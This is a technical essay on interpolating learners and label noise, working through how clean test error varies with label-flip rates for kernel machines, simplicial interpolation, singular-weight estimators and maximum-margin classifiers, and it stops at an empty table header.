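In *Fit without fear*, a review of interpolation and deep learning, Belkin (2021) returned to these experiments with a simpler argument that does not depend on norms. With two classes and no original noise, any predictor has a noisy test error of at least ε/2, and random guessing has an error of 1/2. An interpolating machine has zero training error, so a useful bound on the gap between training and test error must lie between ε/2 and 1/2. At ε = 0.8 the bound must fall between 0.4 and 0.5, so its constants must be accurate to within a factor of 1.25. Belkin knew of no general bound that precise, and it was hard to see how one could exist, since the usual measures of richness contain no information about the noise level.

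*An Interpolation Perspective on Modern Machine Learning* (Belkin, 2018) gives the corresponding range for ten classes as 0.7 to 0.9. Proposition 1 puts the lower end at 0.72.

Later work weakened the conclusion that norms cannot explain such results. In *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021) studied linear regression on high-dimensional Gaussian data. They derived norm-based bounds tight enough to prove that the minimum-norm interpolant can approach the optimum, and they say that such bounds explain benign overfitting "at least in some settings".

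Belkin's review describes machines that interpolate corrupted training data and come close to the Bayes error on "similarly corrupted test data". This confirms that the curves show error measured against noisy test labels.

### From the published gaps to clean error

Subtracting the optimal noisy error from the measured one removes the unavoidable part:

measured noisy error − optimal noisy error = (1 − ε) × (clean error − original Bayes error).

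Dividing the gap by 1 − ε therefore gives the clean error or, if the original classes overlap, its excess over the Bayes error. On the overlapping classes, a gap of 5 points at ε = 0.1 means the machine's clean error is about 5.6 points above the Bayes error of 15.9 per cent.

The table applies the conversion to a two-class problem in which the input fully determines the class. The middle column gives the gap for a learner whose clean error equals p, as is true of the nearest-neighbour rule in the large-sample limit. The right column gives the clean error that a gap of 5 points would imply.

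| Fraction randomised, ε | Share wrong, p | Gap if clean error = p | Clean error if gap = 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5% | 4.5 points | 5.6% |
| 0.2 | 10% | 8 points | 6.3% |
| 0.4 | 20% | 12 points | 8.3% |
| 0.6 | 30% | 12 points | 12.5% |
| 0.8 | 40% | 8 points | 25% |

If a machine's error on noisy labels stays 5 percentage points above the optimum as the noise increases, its error on clean labels rises nonlinearly, from 5.6 to 25 per cent. At ε = 0.8, even a coin flip is only 10 points above the optimum, so a machine can look nearly optimal while making many mistakes on clean labels.

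A perfectly straight noisy-error curve in these plots would be evidence against growth in clean error, including linear growth. By the identity, the curve is straight if clean error stays fixed and bends if clean error grows in proportion to ε.

### Clean error on MNIST

The most precise evidence is in the paper's appendix, which lists exact MNIST test errors at ε = 0 and ε = 0.1 for both kernels and for nearest-neighbour rules. With ten classes, ε = 0.1 makes 9 per cent of the labels wrong. Subtracting 9 points from the noisy error and dividing by 0.9 gives the clean error, if the original labels are correct. These are the results for 15,000 training images.

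| Method | Error at ε = 0 | Noisy error at ε = 0.1 | Clean error at ε = 0.1 | Rise in clean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian kernel | 2.07% | 12.16% | 3.5% | 1.4 points |
| Laplacian kernel | 2.39% | 11.41% | 2.7% | 0.3 points |
| 1 nearest neighbour | 4.60% | 21.21% | 13.6% | 9.0 points |
| 3 nearest neighbours | 4.34% | 14.76% | 6.4% | 2.1 points |
| 5 nearest neighbours | 4.32% | 13.06% | 4.5% | 0.2 points |

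The nearest-neighbour rule can be used to check the conversion, because its error with noise can be calculated from its error without noise. For 15,000 images this calculation gives 20.8 per cent, against a measured 21.2, and for 500 images it gives 28.9 per cent, exactly as measured. If 10 per cent of the labels had actually been wrong, it would give 22.5 and 30.4 per cent. The researchers must therefore have redrawn the MNIST labels, in the test set as well as the training set.

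Dividing each rise in clean error by the share of wrong labels, 9 per cent, gives an average slope of 1.0 for the nearest-neighbour rule, 0.16 for the Gaussian kernel and 0.03 for the Laplacian. Both kernel machines fit all the wrong labels, yet the Laplacian machine's clean error rose about as little as that of a five-neighbour vote, which doesn't interpolate. The Laplacian machine can fit random labels with far less computation than the Gaussian machine, but its clean error rose less. On this evidence, how easily a learner memorises noise does not predict how much the noise raises its clean error.

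The Laplacian machine's rise of 0.3 points could be chance, but the Gaussian machine's rise of 1.4 points is probably real. This assumes the standard test set of 10,000 images, for which the standard error of a converted clean error is almost 0.4 points.

As the training set grew from 500 to 15,000 images, the rise in clean error also shrank, from 4.0 to 1.4 points for the Gaussian kernel and from 2.2 to 0.3 for the Laplacian. For the nearest-neighbour rule, it grew from 7.6 to 9.0 points, approaching its limit of 9. The kernel machines may still be far from their large-sample limit at 15,000 images. According to Kornowski and colleagues, later work proved that minimum-norm kernel interpolation does not reach the optimum in any fixed dimension, so the harm need not shrink to zero.

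These figures support the claim that noise raises clean error, at least for the Gaussian kernel. They cannot show that the rise is linear, because there are only two noise levels and a straight line passes through any two points.

### Corruption of up to 80 per cent

In a further comparison, the researchers randomised 20, 40, 60 and 80 per cent of the labels. In *From Classical Statistics to Modern ML*, Belkin plots the results for both kernels and a neural network, all with zero squared error on the training set, between curves for the optimum and random guessing. In the April 2018 talk, Belkin described a kernel machine on synthetic data with about 60 per cent noise as "only a few percent worse" than the optimum. The 2021 review singles out the Laplacian kernel, whose error stayed very close to the optimum even at 80 per cent noise.

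If "a few percent" means 3 points above the optimum at ε = 0.6, the clean error is 7.5 per cent. A two-class learner that copied labels would have a clean error of 30 per cent and a gap of 12 points, so on this reading the machine was averaging away much of the noise. The evidence is weaker at ε = 0.8, where converting to clean error multiplies both the gap and any error in measuring it by five. Gaps of 1 and 3 points would mean clean errors of 5 and 15 per cent, but both gaps look small on a plot that shows the full range of error rates. With 10,000 test examples, sampling alone would give the clean error a standard error of about 2.5 points.

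The high-noise results therefore put a rough upper limit on clean error, and at moderate noise this limit is well below the nearest-neighbour line. They do not show whether the clean curve is a line, a parabola or flat until the noise is heavy, because telling these shapes apart depends on small departures from the optimum that the plots barely resolve. Testing the same trained machines on the original test labels would have shown the shape directly, as Mallinar and colleagues later did for other learners.

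### The bandwidth and the return of the straight line

Even for a single kernel, the slope depends on the bandwidth. When the bandwidth s is very small, the kernel value for the nearest training input is many times larger than the others, so that input's label decides the prediction. The kernel machine behaves like the nearest-neighbour rule, and its clean error rises with slope one. A larger bandwidth lets more labels influence the prediction.

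An audience member at the 2018 talk raised this possibility, asking what happens when the bandwidth is small. Belkin replied that the machines in the experiments were far from nearest-neighbour rules, whose error on MNIST would be about 3 per cent, roughly twice that of the kernel machines. The MNIST table above supports this, since the kernel machines' clean error rose far less than the nearest-neighbour rule's. Belkin and colleagues had chosen each bandwidth by cross-validation on a small sample, and Belkin thought, but was not certain, that this sample had no added noise. They also tried half and double those values. Belkin said in the talk that such changes made little difference on MNIST without noise, where the error might go from 1.5 to 1.8 per cent.

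For the Laplacian kernel with one-dimensional inputs, the bandwidth has no effect on the predicted class. Between two neighbouring training inputs a and b, the minimum-norm interpolant is

f(x) = [y_a sinh((b − x)/s) + y_b sinh((x − a)/s)] / sinh((b − a)/s),

where sinh is the hyperbolic sine, which is positive for positive arguments. If the two labels agree, f has their sign throughout the interval. If they differ, f changes sign exactly at the midpoint. Beyond the outermost training inputs, f keeps the sign of the last label. The machine therefore makes the same predictions as the nearest-neighbour rule, and its clean error tends to p for every bandwidth. On the 784 pixel values of an MNIST image, the same kernel had an average slope of about 0.03.

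## Interpolation by simplices and by singular weights

The kernel machines on MNIST fitted every wrong label, yet the noise raised their clean error far less than the nearest-neighbour rule's. To explain such results, Belkin, Hsu and Mitra analysed two interpolating rules simple enough to calculate with. The first, simplicial interpolation, has a clean error proportional to p when p is small, with a slope that falls from one towards zero as the input dimension d rises. The second is a weighted vote in which a neighbour's weight becomes infinite as its distance shrinks to zero. The slope of this rule's clean error is zero in the limit of large samples.

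### Linear interpolation inside a simplex

A simplex is the d-dimensional version of a triangle. It has d + 1 corners, so it is a line segment when d = 1 and a tetrahedron when d = 3. Simplicial interpolation divides the region spanned by the training inputs into simplices whose corners are training inputs. To predict at a new input x, the rule finds the simplex that contains x and writes x as a weighted average of its corners, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. The prediction is the same weighted average of the corners' labels.

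At each corner, that corner's weight is 1 and the others are 0, so the rule fits every training label exactly. For classification with labels 0 and 1, it predicts class 1 wherever the average exceeds 1/2. Outside the region spanned by the training inputs, it returns 1/2.

There are many ways to cut the region into simplices. The main results of Belkin, Hsu and Mitra use the Delaunay triangulation, whose simplices all shrink as the sample fills the space. Computing the whole triangulation takes time exponential in d, but a prediction at x requires only the simplex containing x, which linear programming can find in polynomial time.

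### Regression: a slope of 2/(d + 2)

In regression, let f(x) be the noiseless target at x. When the sample is large, the simplex around a new input x is tiny, so f takes nearly the same value at x and at all the corners. The remaining error is the weighted average of the corners' noise terms. Its expected square is σ² times the sum of the squared weights.

A new input is equally likely to fall anywhere in its simplex, so its weights are equally likely to be any list of d + 1 non-negative numbers adding up to 1. For such a list, the average of one squared weight is 2/((d + 1)(d + 2)). Adding up d + 1 of them gives

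excess squared error = 2σ²/(d + 2).

In one dimension, if x lies a fraction t of the way between two neighbouring training inputs, the weights are 1 − t and t. The average of (1 − t)² + t² over t from 0 to 1 is 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3, which matches the formula.

Belkin, Hsu and Mitra prove that the limit is at most 2/(d + 2) times the average noise variance. They assume that the inputs are uniformly distributed on a simple polytope (a convex body such as a cube, where exactly d faces meet at each corner), and that f and the noise variance change smoothly with x. The calculation above shows that the limit equals this bound when σ² is constant.

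The excess is therefore exactly linear in σ², with a slope that shrinks slowly as d rises. Simplex interpolation removes as much noise as a plain average of (d + 2)/2 targets would. In ten dimensions that is six targets, fewer than the simplex's eleven corners because the weights are uneven.

### Classification: a slope of (d + 1)/2^d

For classification, suppose the correct label is 0 at every corner of a d-dimensional simplex and noise has flipped one of them to 1. The weighted average of the labels then equals the weight of the mislabelled corner, so the rule errs where that weight exceeds 1/2. This region is a half-size copy of the simplex at the mislabelled corner, and it fills a fraction 2^(−d) of the volume. In an equilateral triangle, the rule errs on a quarter of the area, while the nearest-neighbour rule would err on a third. In a regular d-dimensional simplex, the nearest-neighbour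 rule would err on 1/(d + 1) of the volume.

When p is small, one of the d + 1 corners is wrong with probability about (d + 1)p, and two or more are wrong only with probability of order p². The clean error is therefore about

(d + 1)p/2^d.

Each added dimension gives a simplex one more corner that could be mislabeled, but it halves the share of the simplex in which each mislabeled corner determines the prediction. The second effect is larger, so the slope of clean test error against label noise falls from 1 in one dimension to 0.5 in three and about 0.011 in ten.

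For larger p, several corners can have wrong labels at once. The probability that t wrong corners have a combined weight above 1/2 equals the probability that d tosses of a fair coin give fewer than t heads. So the limiting clean error at any p is the probability that d fair tosses give fewer heads than there are wrong labels among the d + 1 corners. This equals p in one dimension and 0.5p + 1.5p² − p³ in three.

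| Dimension d | Regression slope, 2/(d + 2) | Classification slope near p = 0 | Clean error at p = 0.1 | Clean error at p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 1 | 10% | 20% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 8.2% | 17.6% |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 6.4% | 15.2% |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 3.8% | 11.3% |
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.011 | 1.0% | 5.7% |

In ten dimensions the linear approximation holds only for very small p. It is a third too low at p = 0.01. At p = 0.1 it gives 0.11 per cent, a tenth of the true value, because most errors there come from simplices with two, three or four wrong corners. Doubling p from 0.1 to 0.2 multiplies the clean error by about 5.5. An experimenter who tried only noise levels of 10 per cent and above would see a steep curve, even though the clean error is linear near zero.

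The clean error also shrinks more slowly with dimension at realistic noise levels than the slope suggests. For a fixed p, each extra dimension eventually multiplies the clean error by 1/2 + √(p(1 − p)). This factor is close to 1/2 only when p is tiny, and it is already 0.8 at p = 0.1.

In one dimension, simplicial interpolation joins neighbouring training points with straight lines. As its bandwidth grows, the Laplacian kernel machine approaches the same function. So does a large collection of random decision trees, each of which places its threshold at random between neighbouring inputs with different labels. All three predict the same classes as the nearest-neighbour rule, even though averaging lowers the slope of regression error against label noise to 2/3.

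### The published bound and its conditions

Belkin, Hsu and Mitra give a bound on the noisy test error. As n grows, its limit is at most

Bayes error × (1 + c₁e^(−c₂d)),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The bound needs a hard margin, which means that at every input the probability of class 1 differs from 1/2 by at least some fixed h > 0. The inputs must again be uniform on a simple polytope, with a Delaunay triangulation. Within each class, the label probabilities must not change too abruptly, and the boundary between the classes must have finite (d − 1)-dimensional volume, so that few simplices straddle it.

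Uniform flips satisfy the margin condition with h = 1/2 − p for every p below 1/2. The Bayes error is then p, and the proof directly bounds the clean error above by a constant times p·e^(−c₂d). Simplices with one wrong corner give a lower bound of order p, so for fixed d, and p kept away from 1/2, the clean error is of order p. At p = 0.1 and d = 10, the identity gives a noisy error of 0.108, which is 8 per cent above the Bayes error. The nearest-neighbour rule's limit is 80 per cent above it.

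The constants in the proof are loose and get looser as h shrinks. At p = 0.2 and d = 10, they give an upper bound of 0.54 on the clean error, which is no better than guessing, while the true value is 0.057.

Without the margin condition, Belkin, Hsu and Mitra use the regression result to show that the noisy error exceeds the Bayes error by at most √(8σ²/(d + 2)). A 0/1 label that is wrong with probability p has variance p(1 − p), so this bound grows like √p when p is near zero. At p = 0.1 and d = 10 the bound is 0.245, about thirty times the true excess of 0.008. Bounds derived from squared error can therefore be very misleading about how classification error depends on p.

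Belkin et al. (2018) call the improvement with dimension a "blessing of dimensionality", but add that the usual curse of dimensionality remains. All these slopes are limits as n grows with d fixed. To come near them, the simplices must be small compared with the regions that the classes occupy, but the typical distance between neighbouring inputs falls only like n^(−1/d). New inputs must also lie inside the convex hull of the training inputs. A ten-dimensional cube has 1,024 corners, and an input near one of them lies outside the hull until enough training inputs fall even closer to that corner. For data with hundreds of dimensions, no realistic sample is large enough to come near the limits.

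### Weights that become infinite

Simplicial interpolation uses only d + 1 labels in each average, however large the sample is, so some noise always remains. A rule that averages more labels as the sample grows can remove this noise, but doing so while fitting each training label exactly is difficult.

The Nadaraya-Watson estimator, a standard method for smoothing data, predicts with a weighted average of the training labels:

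f̂(x) = Σ K((x − xᵢ)/h) yᵢ / Σ K((x − xᵢ)/h).

Here K is a function that determines how a label's weight depends on distance, and the bandwidth h sets the scale. Unlike a kernel machine, this estimator solves no equations. With the usual choices of K it smooths the data and does not interpolate. Belkin, Rakhlin and Tsybakov (2018), in *Does data interpolation contradict statistical optimality?*, instead used the singular kernel

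K(u) = ‖u‖^(−a) if ‖u‖ ≤ 1, and 0 otherwise.

As x approaches a training input, that input's weight tends to infinity while the other weights stay finite. That weight's share of the total therefore tends to 1, and the prediction tends to the input's label. The idea goes back to Donald Shepard, who proposed inverse-distance weights in 1968 for drawing surfaces through irregularly spaced data.

A wrong label decides the vote only extremely close to its own input. For example, with two-dimensional inputs and an exponent of a = 0.8, a new input might have 100 training inputs in the disc set by the bandwidth, ten of them with wrong labels. The average weight of an input in the disc is 2/(2 − 0.8), or about 1.7. For one wrong label to decide the vote, its weight must exceed the net weight of the other 99 labels, about 135. Its input must therefore lie within about 0.2 per cent of the disc's radius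 from the new input, a region covering about five millionths of the disc's area. The chance that any of the ten wrongly labelled inputs is that close is about 0.005 per cent, whereas a rule that copied the nearest label would be wrong 10 per cent of the time.

The survey *Deep learning* (2021) describes such a fit as a smooth estimate with small "spikes" added at the data points. The spikes make the fit exact, and the smooth part determines nearly all predictions on new inputs.

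### Conditions and convergence rate

Belkin, Rakhlin and Tsybakov split the expected squared error into two parts. The first comes from noise and is at most a constant times σ²/(nh^d). Since nh^d is proportional to the number of training inputs within distance h, the noise averages out almost as in a plain average. The second comes from the variation of f within the bandwidth. If |f(x) − f(z)| is at most a constant times ‖x − z‖^r, for some r between 0 and 1, this part is at most a constant times h^(2r).

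A larger h reduces the first part and increases the second. Setting h = n^(−1/(2r + d)) balances them and gives an error of order

n^(−2r/(2r + d)).

No method, interpolating or not, can achieve a faster rate over all functions with this smoothness. With r = 1, halving the error takes about 2.8 times as many examples in one dimension and 64 times as many in ten.

The proof requires a < d/2, because the noise bound involves the average squared weight. In d dimensions, the number of training inputs at distance ρ grows like ρ^(d−1), so this average contains the integral of ρ^(−2a)·ρ^(d−1) from 0 to 1, which is finite only when a < d/2. The input density must also be bounded above and away from zero, and the noise variance must be bounded. With a further condition on the density, the result extends to smoother functions, up to r = 2.

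Chhor, Sigalla and Tsybakov (2022), in *Benign overfitting and adaptive nonparametric regression*, removed the upper limit on r. They used singular weights to fit local polynomials instead of local averages. The user doesn't need to know the smoothness in advance, only to choose an upper limit for it, which can be as high as desired.

Belkin, Hsu and Mitra analyse a similar method that takes a weighted average of the k nearest labels, where each weight depends on the neighbour's distance divided by the distance to neighbour k + 1. Under the same condition a < d/2, the noise part is of order σ²/k, and choosing k = n^(2r/(2r + d)) gives the same optimal rate. An early version of their paper had a slower rate, and they credit Belkin, Rakhlin and Tsybakov's result with prompting the sharper analysis. *Statistical Optimality of Interpolated Nearest Neighbor Algorithms* (2018) argued that the derivation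 of the rate relied on a heuristic estimate of the distance to the k-th neighbour, and gave a proof that can also cover power-law weights.

For classification, Belkin et al. (2018) bound the probability that the rule disagrees with the Bayes-optimal classifier by a sum of three terms. When every label is flipped with the same probability p, this is the clean error. The first term is the share of inputs too close to the class boundary. The second is the small probability that the k nearest neighbours are unusually far away. The third comes from noise and is at most a constant times 1/(k(1 − 2p)²).

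All three terms vanish if k tends to infinity while k/n tends to zero. The clean error therefore tends to zero for every p below 1/2, so the limiting noise profile has slope zero until it jumps to 1/2 at p = 1/2.

### The Hilbert kernel

*The Hilbert Kernel Regression Estimate* (Devroye, Györfi and Krzyzak, 1998) gave the first proof that an interpolating estimator of this type can converge to the truth. It studied K(u) = 1/‖u‖^d with no cut-off, so every training point affects every prediction. The method has nothing to tune, because changing the bandwidth h multiplies all the weights by the same factor, which cancels in the average. The estimate converges in probability whenever the inputs have a density and the targets are bounded.

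The drawback is slow convergence. According to *AI without networks* (Mitra and Sire, 2021), the excess squared error at x is asymptotically σ²(x)/ln n in every dimension, where σ²(x) is the noise variance at x, as though the estimate averaged only ln n labels. With a million examples, the excess error is about 7 per cent of the noise variance, and halving it would take a million times as many examples.

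For classification, Mitra and Sire bound the excess error by about 2σ(x)/√(ln n), which is 0.16 for a million examples at p = 0.1. A direct estimate is much smaller. The total weight is about ln n times the typical weight of the nearest neighbour, so a single wrong label outweighs the rest with probability roughly p/((1 − 2p) ln n). For small p, the clean error at a million examples is nearly linear in p, with a slope of about 0.07. The slope tends to zero as n grows, but so slowly that in practice it would look like a small positive constant.

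### One exponent, three regimes

Changing the exponent of the Hilbert kernel changes the type of overfitting. In *Beyond Benign Overfitting in Nadaraya-Watson Interpolators*, Barzilai, Kornowski and Shamir (2025) weight each training point's label by ‖x − xᵢ‖^(−a). They prove that, in d dimensions, overfitting can be catastrophic when a < d, is benign when a = d, and is tempered when a > d.

Grouping the training points into shells around x, each twice as far away as the one before, shows where the thresholds come from. Each shell has about 2^d times as many points as the previous one, and each point has 2^(−a) times the weight. If a < d, the distant shells have most of the weight. If a = d, all shells have about the same total weight, so the many nearby shells together outweigh the few that reach into other classes. If a > d, a few nearest neighbours determine the prediction.

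When a is below the threshold d, the limiting prediction is the sign of a weighted average of the labels over the whole input distribution. With labels of +1 and −1, uniform flips multiply this average by 1 − 2p, which doesn't change its sign when p is below 1/2. The limiting clean error is therefore the same for every such p, including p = 0. Suppose the inputs are uniform on an interval, with the middle fifth in one class and the rest in the other. With a = 1/2, the rule eventually assigns the whole interval to the larger class, so its clean error is 20 per cent at every noise level below 1/2. These errors come from the influence of distant, correctly labelled points.

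This is consistent with the good results for a < d/2, because the kernel of Belkin, Rakhlin and Tsybakov gives zero weight to points beyond a distance h that shrinks as n grows.

Above the threshold (a > d), Barzilai and colleagues prove that the limiting clean error is at most a constant times p multiplied by a power of log(1/p), and at least a constant times some power of p. These bounds are consistent with a linear relation but don't prove it. An exact calculation proves that the relation is linear, at least when the inputs have a continuous density and the class boundary has probability zero.

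Close to x, a large sample looks like points scattered evenly at random, nearly all from the same class. The sum of their labels, weighted by ‖x − xᵢ‖^(−a), then follows a stable distribution, one of a family of heavy-tailed distributions that includes the Cauchy. A classical formula for the probability that such a variable is negative gives

clean error = 1/2 − (a/(πd)) · arctan((1 − 2p) · tan(πd/(2a))).

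Near p = 0, this rises linearly with slope sin(πd/a)/(πd/a).

| Exponent a | Slope near p = 0 | Clean error at p = 0.1 | Clean error at p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| d | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.25d | 0.23 | 2.9% | 7.2% |
| 1.5d | 0.41 | 4.8% | 11.6% |
| 2d | 0.64 | 7.0% | 15.6% |
| 4d | 0.90 | 9.3% | 19.0% |
| tending to infinity | 1 | 10% | 20% |

As a tends to infinity, the nearest label outweighs all the others and the rule becomes the nearest-neighbour rule. A single family of rules, all fitting the same data exactly, thus covers every slope from zero to one. Only the last row gives a straight line over the whole range of p, though the curve for a = 4d is nearly straight.

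The results matter for choosing the exponent when the data's true dimension is unknown, for example when images with many pixels vary in only a few ways. Barzilai and colleagues conclude that overestimating the dimension does less harm than underestimating it. An exponent 25 per cent too high gives a clean error of 2.9 per cent at p = 0.1, while one that is too low can cause errors even without noise. Their experiments, with 2,000 training points on a line and on a sphere, showed the same pattern.

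### Errors that remain around wrong labels

Even when its average error tends to zero, the rule must predict the wrong class at every wrongly labelled training input. With continuous weights, it is also wrong in a small region around each of these inputs. As n grows, the number of these regions increases, but they shrink fast enough for their total probability to tend to zero.

Belkin, Hsu and Mitra nevertheless prove that for any distance, however small, a large enough sample makes it very likely that every possible input has a misclassified one within that distance. The proof needs only an exact fit and some label noise everywhere, because wrongly labelled training inputs turn up in every neighbourhood as the sample grows. With a million training inputs spread over a unit square and p = 0.1, the nearest wrong label is on average 0.0016 away. Yet in the earlier example with 100 neighbours,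 only about one random input in 20,000 would be misclassified.

They suggest this as a possible source of adversarial examples, inputs that a classifier gets wrong after a change too small for a person to notice. Such inputs are hard to find by random sampling but easy to find by deliberate search, as we would expect from the geometry. Clean test error is measured on random inputs, so these regions barely affect it.

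With the Hilbert kernel, the prediction at any fixed input x also keeps going wrong as training points are added. The nth training point has a probability of about p/(n ln n) of carrying a wrong label and landing close enough to x to outweigh all the earlier ones. These probabilities sum to infinity, although extremely slowly, so with probability one the prediction at x is wrong infinitely many times. This is why Devroye and colleagues could prove convergence in probability but showed that almost sure convergence fails. Belkin, Hsu and Mitra expected their weighted-neighbour rules to behave similarly. But when a < d/2 and k grows like a power of n, the corresponding sum is finite, which suggests that the prediction at each fixed input eventually stays correct.

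## Maximum-margin linear classifiers: finite-sample bounds

In a fixed dimension, the weighted votes from the last section remove label noise only as the sample grows large. A linear classifier can remove it with a small sample if the dimension d is much larger than the number of examples n. Chatterji and Long proved this for the maximum-margin classifier. Their bound contains a term equal to p that comes from the wrong labels in the test data, but Kornowski and colleagues cite the result as a reason to expect clean error to grow linearly with p.

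### Why gradient descent finds the largest margin

A linear classifier multiplies each coordinate of an input by a weight, adds up the results and predicts the sign of the sum, w·x. The inputs with w·x = 0 form a flat boundary between the two predicted classes. When d exceeds n, some boundary almost always separates the training examples exactly as labelled, wrong labels included, and infinitely many others do so too. The maximum-margin classifier, also known as the hard-margin support vector machine, keeps its boundary as far as possible from the nearest training input. It is the w with the smallest norm that satisfies

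yᵢ(w·xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example.

The distance from xᵢ to the boundary is |w·xᵢ|/‖w‖, so every training input is at least 1/‖w‖ away. Minimising ‖w‖ maximises this minimum distance. The inputs at exactly this distance are the support vectors.

Logistic regression leads to the same classifier, although its loss has no explicit margin term. The loss is the sum of log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w·xᵢ))) over the training examples. Once w classifies them all as labelled, doubling w lowers every term, so the loss has no minimum and w keeps growing under gradient descent. Each step adds a weighted sum of the vectors yᵢxᵢ to w, and an example's weight in this sum is roughly exp(−yᵢ(w·xᵢ)). An example with yᵢ(w·xᵢ) = 10 therefore has about 22,000 times the weight of one farther from the boundary, with a value of 20. Eventually only the nearest examples affect the direction of w. Daniel Soudry and colleagues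 proved in 2018 that, with small enough steps, this direction converges to that of the maximum-margin classifier.

### Two clusters with corrupted labels

Chatterji and Long draw each correct label as +1 or −1 with equal probability. Inputs of class +1 are centred at μ, and those of class −1 at −μ. Up to a rotation, an input's deviation from its centre has d independent coordinates with mean zero and tails no heavier than a normal distribution's. The average squared length of this deviation must be at least a fixed fraction of d. Two normal clusters with equal variance in every direction fit this description.

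An adversary may then corrupt a share p of the labels, choosing which inputs get wrong ones. Flipping each label independently with probability p is a special case. The share must be below 1/C, where C is a large, unspecified constant. The same constant appears in four other assumptions, in which δ is the probability that the training sample is too unusual for the bound to hold.

| Assumption | In words |
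|---|---|
| δ < 1/C | The permitted probability of failure is small. |
| n ≥ C log(1/δ) | The sample is large enough for its share of wrong labels to be close to p. |
| d ≥ C max(‖μ‖²n, n² log(n/δ)) | The dimension far exceeds n², and also n times the squared length of μ. |
| ‖μ‖² ≥ C log(n/δ) | The centres are far enough apart for every training input to lie clearly on its own class's side along μ. |

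The condition on d is strict. For n = 100, n² log n is about 46,000, so d would have to exceed that even if C were 1.

### The bound and its proof

Under these assumptions, with probability at least 1 − δ,

noisy error ≤ p + exp(−c‖μ‖⁴/d),

where c is a positive constant.

The noisy error is at most p plus the clean error, so the proof only has to bound the clean error. For a new input whose correct label is y, the score y(w·x) has mean w·μ and varies around it by about ‖w‖. A standard tail inequality then gives

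clean error ≤ exp(−c(w·μ)²/‖w‖²).

For normal clusters with unit variance, *Benign Overfitting and the Geometry of the Ridge Regression Solution* (2025) gives the exact clean error, Φ(−w·μ/‖w‖), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Either way, the clean error depends on the margin along μ, the distance w·μ/‖w‖ from μ to the boundary.

Chatterji and Long show that this distance is at least a constant times ‖μ‖²/√d. They analyze gradient descent on the exponential loss, which converges to the same direction as gradient descent on the logistic loss. At each step, correctly labelled examples increase w·μ and wrongly labelled ones reduce it. The size of each example's effect is the step size times the example's current loss times a factor between 0.5‖μ‖² and 1.5‖μ‖². If the wrongly labelled examples account for at most an eighth of the total loss, w·μ grows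 at each step by at least ‖μ‖²/4 times the step size times the total loss. (The published proof uses a quarter instead of an eighth, which would make this lower bound zero, but a larger C fixes the error.) Since every training input has length of order √d, ‖w‖ grows at each step by at most a constant times √d times the step size times the total loss. Dividing the first growth rate by the second gives the bound on the distance.

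Chatterji and Long must still show that the wrongly labelled examples contribute only a small share of the loss, even though the exponential loss is largest for examples that the classifier gets wrong. They prove that, throughout training, the largest loss of any example is at most a constant times the smallest.

The training examples' losses stay similar because random vectors in high dimension are nearly orthogonal. A training input has squared length of order d, while the inner product of two different inputs is at most of order ‖μ‖² + √(d log(n/δ)). A gradient step therefore lowers an example's loss mainly through that example's own term, and larger losses fall faster. The other examples together contribute at most n times the typical inner product, which the condition on d keeps small compared with d. The wrongly labelled examples' share of the total loss is therefore at most a constant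 times p, and the requirement p < 1/C keeps this share below an eighth.

### Where the wrong labels go

If the losses are all similar, w is roughly proportional to the sum of the vectors yᵢxᵢ. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers and Leaky ReLU Networks from KKT Conditions* (2023) splits such a sum into a multiple of μ, which classifies new inputs well, and a sum of the random scatter in the training inputs, which only helps fit the training labels.

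Suppose n = 100, d = 100,000, ‖μ‖² = 100 and p = 0.05, with unit-variance normal clusters. For a wrongly labelled training input, the multiple of μ adds about −9,000 to the score for its given label, and the input's own scatter adds about +100,000, so the classifier easily fits the wrong label. For a new input, the multiple of μ adds 9,000 in favour of the correct class. The training scatter has no systematic relation to this input, so it adds only a random error of about 3,200.

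Most features may carry no information about the class, but they still give each training input its own direction. Chatterji and Long compare these irrelevant features to the slack variables that soft-margin support vector machines use to permit some training errors.

In this example, w and μ are about 74 degrees apart, yet the clean error is only about 0.4 per cent. Chatterji and Long explain such accuracy by comparing it to a vote among 100 independent experts who are each right with probability 3/4. Even if someone reverses 25 of the votes, the majority is right more than 95 per cent of the time.

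### A scaling example and the simulations

Suppose that only s of the d features are relevant and that each has mean γ in one class and −γ in the other, so ‖μ‖² = γ²s. Let d = n³ and s = n^1.75 with γ fixed. Then ‖μ‖²n grows like n^2.75, more slowly than d, so the assumptions hold once n is large. The exponent in the bound is

‖μ‖⁴/d = γ⁴n^3.5/n³ = γ⁴√n.

Raising n from 100 to 10,000 increases this exponent tenfold, even though the share of relevant features falls from 0.3 to 0.001 per cent. The noisy error approaches p, and the clean error approaches zero.

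In their first simulation, Chatterji and Long used n = 100 examples with features equal to +1 or −1. The first 100 features each matched the correct label with probability 0.7, and the rest were random, with +1 and −1 equally likely. They flipped each label with probability 0.05, varied the number of features d from 100 to 3,000, and averaged over 500 samples. Training error was zero in every run. Test error fell as d increased beyond n, then rose as irrelevant features accumulated. The theorem would require a d of 46,000, so the classifier performed well at dimensions far below those the proof covers.

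Another simulation with 10 per cent noise increased s and d together. The test error stayed constant with s = √d, but with s = d^0.55 or d^0.65 it approached the optimum of about 10 per cent, so the clean error approached zero. None of the simulations varied the noise rate alone, so they do not measure how clean test error changes with the noise rate.

### The linear term belongs to the test labels

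Chatterji and Long note that their analysis also bounds error against correct labels, and that the bound is the same "but without the η", where η is their symbol for the noise rate p. So

clean error ≤ exp(−c‖μ‖⁴/d)

for every p below 1/C. The right-hand side doesn't depend on p. As ‖μ‖⁴/d grows, the clean error tends to zero at each of these noise levels, which is benign overfitting. The noisy error tends to p, as it would for a perfect predictor. The theorem therefore doesn't support the claim that clean error grows linearly with p.

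A bound that doesn't depend on p still allows the actual clean error to rise with p, and it does rise at finite sample sizes. For unit-variance normal clusters with d much larger than n, we can calculate it approximately by treating the scatter of different training inputs as exactly orthogonal. The clean error is then Φ(−t), where

1/t² = [d/(n‖μ‖⁴) + (1 + 4p(1 − p))/‖μ‖² + 4p(1 − p)n/d] / (1 − 2p)².

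The table applies this formula with n = 100 and d = 100,000.

| Flip probability p | Clean error, ‖μ‖² = 50 | Clean error, ‖μ‖² = 100 | Clean error, ‖μ‖² = 200 |
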